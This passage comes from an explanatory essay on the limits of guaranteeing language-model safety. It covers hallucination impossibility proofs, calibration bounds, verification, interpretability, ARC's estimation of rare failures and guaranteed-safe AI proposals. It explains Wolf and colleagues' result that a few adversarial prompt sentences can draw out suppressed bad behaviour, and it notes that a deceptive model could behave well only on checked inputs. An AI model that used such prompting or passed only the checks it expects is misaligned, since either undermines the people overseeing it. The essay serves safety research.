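Searching for violations doesn't solve this either. One bad run proves that an agent is unsafe, but *Safety Is Π₁* shows that under any computable rule for when to stop, the search will end without finding a violation in infinitely many unsafe programs. These results concern being right in every case and don't set a minimum failure rate. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), which applies computability theory to filters on model output, also qualifies its results for bounded outputs and average error.

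### Every model is wrong about something

The best-known impossibility result about language models concerns hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a broader definition, under which a model hallucinates if it gives anything but the correct answer to even one question. Their proof lists all the models in one order and all the questions in another, then chooses the correct answers so that each model gets at least one wrong:

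| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correct answer | No | Yes | Yes |

The proof defines the correct answer to question 1 to differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to differ from model 2's, and so on, so every model in the list gets at least one question wrong. The list can include every version of every model at every stage of training, so more data doesn't help. If there are enough possible answers, the correct answer to each question can be defined to differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. Model 20 is then wrong on question 20 and every later one, which is infinitely many questions.

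Xu and colleagues conclude from their proof that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world. The step from the proof to real use is weak, because the proof defines the correct answers so that they contradict every model on a list. The correct answer to a real question, such as whether a late fee applies, depends on the company's rules and not on how those models would reply.

A more practical part of the paper covers questions that need more computing than a model has. For example, there are about 10^15 strings of 50 letters made from "a" and "b", and no model can list them all in a reply of ordinary length. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem about individual models does not apply to models that use outside knowledge, such as a database.

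Suzuki and colleagues accept that the errors are unavoidable in this setting but argue that they can be negligibly rare. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the 20th then fails about once in a million uses.

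One proof shows that for any set of correct answers and any fixed profile of use, enough training data can bring the failure rate as close to zero as desired, with high probability. The data must have correct answers and come from the same profile as future use. The proof uses a program that stores each training question with its answer and returns an empty reply to everything else. As the examples accumulate, the stored questions cover nearly everything users ask.

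If 99.5% of messages had at most 20 characters, chosen from 26 letters and a space, the formula would require about 10^34 examples to get the failure rate below 1% with 99% confidence. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enormous amounts of data are unavoidable without assumptions about the structure of language, though they don't suggest that real models need that much. They also prove that no fixed amount of data is enough for every profile. Their reply to Xu and colleagues therefore supports a low failure rate for a given profile, but not a universal guarantee.

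### Error rates of calibrated models

Other work gives a minimum error rate instead of proving that some error exists. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that a model can't work out from other facts. They consider calibrated models, whose probabilities for statements match how often such statements occur in their training text.

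The proof starts with a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the facts in a large training set appear only once, then about 20% of future facts from the same source will be new. A calibrated model must give about that much probability to statements that aren't in its training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

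Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend this to models that receive prompts and may reply "I don't know". With at least 99% probability, the error rate is at least

*s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *s* is the share of the *N* training examples whose question appears only once, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures the departure from calibration. A birthday has 364 wrong answers. With *s* at 20%, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18%. The result is nearly tight, because a calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to *s*.

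Kalai and Vempala warn that their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. It doesn't imply errors on facts that appear many times in the training text, or on arithmetic, which follows rules. It applies to base models, which have learned only to predict text. Later training often makes models less calibrated and can reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a calculator and a database of checked answers could avoid hallucinating by replying "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that errors persist after later training partly because of how models are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong, so guessing always has a better expected score than abstaining.

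Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that, in Kalai and Vempala's setting, a model that assigns probability to statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone doesn't remove the problem. But the setting assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption fails for facts such as sums, because a model that has learned to add can distinguish correct sums from incorrect ones even if it has never seen them.

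### Behaviours that training weakens

Developers train models to avoid harmful behaviour, but the training may only make that behaviour rarer. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, represent a model as a mixture of two sources of text, a badly behaved one with a small weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. They prove that if α is above zero, some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as the bad source. The prompt needs at most about

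(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences. Here β measures how much each sentence helps to tell the two sources apart, and ε is how close the model's average behaviour score comes to that of the bad source.

The proof uses Bayes' rule. Each sentence more typical of the bad source multiplies the odds that the text comes from that source, so those odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt. If α is one in a billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, fewer than three such sentences are enough. Making the behaviour another 1,000 times rarer adds less than one sentence, so the prompt an attacker needs grows only slowly as training improves.

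The result depends on the mixture assumption, and it requires that the two sources remain distinguishable and that the bad one keep behaving badly after every prompt. Wolf and colleagues found behaviour consistent with the theory in Llama 2, an older open model, where about three sentences were enough to bring out the bad behaviour. They couldn't extract the two sources from the model, so they used separately trained models as stand-ins. The theorem doesn't apply if training removes a behaviour completely, and it covers only a model without outside controls. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could in theory act as a safeguard, which is one reason for a security claim to state the maximum length.

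### A finite set of fixes

An operator might instead try to fix each type of failure individually. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov and colleagues prove that no finite set of fixes is enough for a domain with an endless supply of new failure types. They define such a domain as one with an infinite sequence of failures in which any finite set of fixes that handles the earlier failures misses the next one. A finite set that handled every failure would handle the first 100 and so, by definition, miss the 101st, which is a contradiction.

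The proof is correct but follows almost directly from the definition. The paper assumes the more substantial claim, that open-ended use of language models is such a domain, and whether this is true depends on what counts as a failure. If refusing is acceptable, a single fix that refuses every request prevents all other failures. Arbuzov and colleagues also point out that the missed types may together be extremely rare, so the result doesn't imply a high failure rate.

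Their positive result concerns a fixed deployment with set tasks, users, documents and rules, much like a declared scenario. If it has *C* types of failure, hard decisions go wrong at rate *e*, and the target is ε, the number of fixes needed is at most about

*C*^(1 − ε/*e*).

One catalogue groups the failures of 83 models into 17 types. If *C* is 17, reducing the error rate per hard decision from 10% to 2% would take ten fixes. A refund with three hard decisions would still fail about 6% of the time, and reducing that failure rate to 1% would take 16 of the 17 possible fixes.

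The algebra is proved, but it assumes that the list of failure types is finite, that a few types cause most failures according to a particular curve, and that each fix removes its whole type. Another assumption is that the number of known types grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. If it does, finding five more types takes about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many. Nobody has published a curve of this kind for language-model errors. The formula can help an operator plan repairs, but a bounded failure-rate claim still needs a test of the repaired system.

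### Which universal claims survive

| Universal claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The system answers every question correctly and never abstains | Ruled out, since some questions need more computing than it has |
| One checker correctly classifies every possible program as safe or unsafe | Ruled out |
| A clean test of some inputs proves that all the others are safe, with no further assumptions | Ruled out |
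| The failure rate is below 1% for every profile | Possible, but only if it is below 1% on every input |
| The system never makes a false statement | Possible if it gives only checked answers and otherwise abstains |
| The assistant never changes an account | Possible if the permissions are correct and it has no way around them |

The guarantees that still hold rely on restrictions such as the permissions and format checks described earlier, which limit what the system can do, so proving them doesn't require predicting what the model will write.

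None of these proofs shows that a fixed model must give wrong billing advice. But an operator who lets the model answer freely will find it hard in practice to guarantee that it never does, because there are too many inputs to test and no established way to infer the model's behaviour on the untested ones.

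## What a general theory of language models would have to supply

Nobody tests a bridge under every possible load. Engineers rely on mechanics to connect the loads they have tested with the ones they haven't. For a simple beam supported at both ends, a load *F* in the middle produces a sag of

*F* · *L*³ / (48 · *E* · *I*),

where *L* is the length of the beam, *E* is the stiffness of the material and *I* depends on the shape of the cross-section. If 10 tonnes makes the beam sag by 5 millimetres, 7 tonnes will make it sag by 3.5, and nobody has to try it. The formula holds only until the steel starts to bend permanently, but engineers can calculate that load too.

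A theory can still fail when the people using it leave something out. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State could carry its traffic, but it collapsed in 1940, four months after opening, because its designers hadn't allowed for how a steady wind could set the deck twisting.

No theory explains language models the way mechanics explains bridges. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) compares the models to plants, which people grow, rather than bridges, which people build, and notes that steam engines worked long before thermodynamics explained them. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) agree that no unified framework explains why neural networks perform so well, but argue that one is emerging.

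The counterpart would be a derivation that starts from a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or from its training data and method, and ends with an upper bound on the rate of a named failure on untested inputs. Even a narrow theory could help. Suppose one showed that rewording a billing question never changes the chance of a severe failure by more than 0.1 percentage points. An operator who had tested 20 standard questions in customers' own words, and had a simultaneous 1% bound for each, could then promise a rate of at most 1.1% for any mix of those questions in any wording, even wording chosen by an attacker. No one can currently justify such a figure, and the experiment by Sclar and colleagues shows that changing only the format could affect an early model far more.

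### Laws about averages

Scaling laws are the best-known quantitative regularities in the field. Within one family of models, test loss falls as a power of the amount of computing, the amount of data and the size of the network. The loss is the average of −ln *q* over the tokens of a test text, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the exponent for computing is 0.05, ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. Developers fit the exponents to smaller models and extrapolate because, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can yet reliably predict them from the data and the design of the network.

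Even a perfect forecast of a model's average loss would reveal almost nothing about failures that affect very few tokens. Suppose one token in a million states whether a late fee applies, and a new model's probability for the correct word drops from 99% to 50%. The loss on that token rises by ln(0.99/0.50), or 0.68, which raises the average by less than one millionth. If the loss on ordinary text improved by 0.1, the average would still fall by almost exactly 0.1.

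Some laws of training are more exact. When each training step uses all the data, the sharpest curvature of the loss surface typically rises and then levels off near 2/η, where η is the step size. Researchers have explained why it levels off there, and their predictions closely match experiments. A failure-rate claim would need a result this precise about a model's replies. The emerging theory instead describes coarse statistics of training, with more emphasis on accurate average-case predictions than on rigorous worst-case bounds.

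Sceptics object that decades of work have produced no theory and that language models are far more complicated than anything theorists can solve. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers have had highly successful networks to experiment on for only a short time, and that they can measure every weight and activation in them. They concede that working up to language models will be a "heavy lift" and hope for theories of separate components in the near term. They also list the structure of natural data as an open problem, which matters for billing advice because whether a model learns a fee rule depends on the text it is trained on as well as the training method. Their evidence makes a useful science of training look likely, but it gives much less reason to expect bounds on particular failures.

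### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification is designed to prove bounds. A verifier starts with a range of inputs, calculates the range of values that each unit in the first layer can take, and continues layer by layer to the output. If the whole output range is acceptable, the network is safe for every input in the starting range, including those nobody tested.

The calculated ranges are often much too wide. Suppose an input *x* lies between 0 and 1, two units each copy it, and the output is the first unit minus the second, which is always 0. A verifier that tracks only ranges records only that both units lie between 0 and 1, so it calculates an output range of −1 to 1. This extra width can build up at every layer. An exact verifier avoids it by treating each unit's on and off states as separate cases, but 300 units can have about 10^90 combinations of states.

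Verifiers have therefore worked best on networks far smaller than a chatbot, and on narrow properties, such as an image keeping its label when no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Wadhwa and colleagues did calculate exact bounds for language models with billions of parameters, but each bound covers only one prompt and a short reply.

A larger verifier would still need a formal statement of what to prove. The pixel property can be written in one line of mathematics, but "materially wrong advice" has no such definition. Simon and colleagues invite readers to write down a function that distinguishes dogs from cats using pixel values, and remark that people invented deep learning because this is so difficult. An operator could use a trained judge as the definition, but the proof would then show only that the judge never flags a reply. Any failure the judge misses could still occur.

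### What individual neurons explain

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes an ambitious hope for the field, to read a network like a computer program and explain it in a way that holds in every context. Neurons, the network's individual units, seemed unsuitable for this because many responded to several unrelated things.

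Results from October and November 2026 are more encouraging. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, examined Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the minimum activation strength included and on what counts as one job.

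*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts were still spread across neurons, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons.

The size of the advance is disputed. *I Can See Everything* (2026) points out that the widely quoted jump from 1.7% of neurons to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The lower figure came from GPT-2 XL in 2023. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of that model's neurons. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. He called it "not a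 significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

Nanda's other objection, that a harmless-looking neuron could contribute to something harmful in combination with others, bears more directly on guarantees. A list of what each neuron does doesn't bound what combinations of neurons do, just as a list of correct instructions doesn't show that a program is correct.

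To get a bound, researchers would need to know how far the network's behavior can differ from their explanation of it. If they replace the model with a simplified version that they fully understand, the original model's failure rate is at most the simplified version's rate plus the share of use on which only one of the two fails. Measuring that share on a sample could miss differences on rare or untested inputs, so the researchers would have to derive it from the model's weights.

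The closest measurements so far do not bound a failure rate. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. As with late fees, a small change in average loss can hide a large change in one behaviour. They also described what each neuron does and used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations. When a neuron was switched off, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage that the method could at best have repaired. That is impressive as an explanation, but a theory that supports a bound of 0.1% would also have to account for the remaining 27%.

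Knowledge of a network's parts can disprove a claim more easily than it can prove one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested methods meant to make models forget dangerous information about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which a test of the model's answers could easily miss. Nanda's team had already moved from complete reverse-engineering towards practical problems on which it can measure progress, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains.

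### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton ran their experiments on rare outputs, wants an algorithm to explain a network's behavior. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people, as long as the algorithm can use it to calculate how often the network behaves in a given way.

For example, suppose a single unit receives 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent and follow the standard bell curve, and outputs that value if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The input then follows a bell curve with standard deviation √(3² + 4²), or 5, and the average output is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Averaging 10,000 random runs would typically give an estimate that is off by about 0.03. In later layers the values are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve, so ARC's method also tracks the most important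 deviations from that curve.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports results for simple networks with random weights. To reach an error of about ε on a network of width *n*, sampling takes computing time proportional to *n*²/ε², while ARC's method takes time proportional to *n*/ε². With four hidden layers of 256 units, the method outperformed sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations. It often took longer in practice because ARC hadn't optimised the code for the hardware.

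*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that the method's advantage over sampling grows for rare events. Using about as much computing as *N* samples would take, the method sometimes estimated a probability 100 times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30%, whereas *N* samples would usually include no such event.

These networks are untrained, however. Training creates specific patterns that the method doesn't track, and ARC hopes to supply them as "advice" collected during training. One reason to collect it then is that most cryptographers believe a program can be disguised so well that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were disguised like this, studying them after training would be hopeless. ARC is also inviting outsiders to improve its estimates for random networks, starting with networks of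 eight hidden layers, and is offering at least $100,000 in prizes (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

The estimates aren't upper bounds, even where they work well. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating each event separately takes about 3 million samples and gives a combined probability of 10^−18, which would take about 10^18 samples to measure directly. But if the independence assumption were wrong and the events always happened together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

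ARC replies that such a coincidence must have a structural cause, which better advice would identify. Until the estimator has that advice, its estimate can be badly wrong. In another of ARC's examples, a rough argument predicts that a network's average output is 0, but the 100 inputs checked, out of 2^*n*, all produce 1. Without an explanation, the estimator is not allowed to assume that other inputs behave the same way, so it returns 100/2^*n*. If 1 stood for a failure, it would report a rate close to zero after 100 failures in 100 trials. ARC imposes this rule because a deceptive model could behave well on exactly the inputs that people check, but an operator who had drawn the trials at random would be foolish to ignore the results.

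The principle that some such algorithm can always match sampling is a conjecture. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* admits that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and calls continued failure a potential "huge red flag". For a failure-rate claim, success would mean estimating how often rare failures occur in trained models, then proving limits on the error of those estimates. ARC is working towards the estimates but doesn't promise the proofs.

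### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

Other researchers think much stronger guarantees are possible. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose building systems from three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces either a checkable proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. For refunds, the world model could be the company's ledger, and the specification could be that no customer receives more than they paid. Such a guarantee would be worth having and wouldn't require anyone to understand the language model, because the verifier could check each proposed refund.

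The harm from wrong advice is harder to predict, since it depends on what the customer does next. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest a way to handle such uncertainty. Before each action, a guard evaluates the action under many theories of how the world works and blocks it if a theory that is still plausible predicts too much harm.

Ville's inequality, which also justifies the running score for stopping a test early, shows how to choose the plausible theories. If the true theory is on the list, there is at most a 5% chance that its probability, updated on the evidence, ever falls below 5% of its starting value. Suppose it started at 20%. The guard then keeps every theory with a current probability of at least 1%:

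| Theory's current probability | Chance of harm it predicts |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 8% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 5% |

The average prediction is about 0.12%, but the guard uses the highest, 5%. With a limit of 1%, it blocks the action.

The bound can be wrong if the true theory isn't on the list. If the list is long enough to ensure that the true theory is included, that theory may start with a probability of one in a million, and the guard must then keep every theory with a probability above 5 in 100 million. Some of those theories will predict disaster from almost any action, so the guard will block useful ones. Calculating the probabilities for so many theories is also infeasible, and approximating them reintroduces an error that someone has to bound.

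Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to surround a model with guards, and they call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. They add that many serious accidents happen when components that each meet their requirements interact in unexpected ways, often because engineers drew the system's boundary too narrowly. A world model can also be drawn too narrowly, and a proof based on it would not reveal what was left out. This objection is strong for advice to the public but weak for the ledger, where the boundary is clear.

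### What a theory could change

The lack of a general theory explains only some of the missing guarantees. Others would be impossible even with a perfect theory, because no theory could produce a checker that correctly classifies every possible program, or let a model deduce a stranger's birthday. Some guarantees need no theory of language at all, such as the one that account permissions already provide. And if the assistant does misread one question about split payments, the operator would still have to fix the mistake even if a perfect theory had predicted it.

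Free-text answers to questions that nobody tested fall between these extremes, and a theory could help a great deal with them. A result about how models respond to reworded questions would extend a claim to more inputs. Even a partial theory could shorten a test by justifying more confidence before it starts, as design evidence does in conservative Bayesian inference.

A theory of the model would not supply the operational profile. As the Alignment Research Center notes, nobody can deduce from a network how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice. The operator of a billing service would still have to count its customers' questions, and recount them when the tariffs change.
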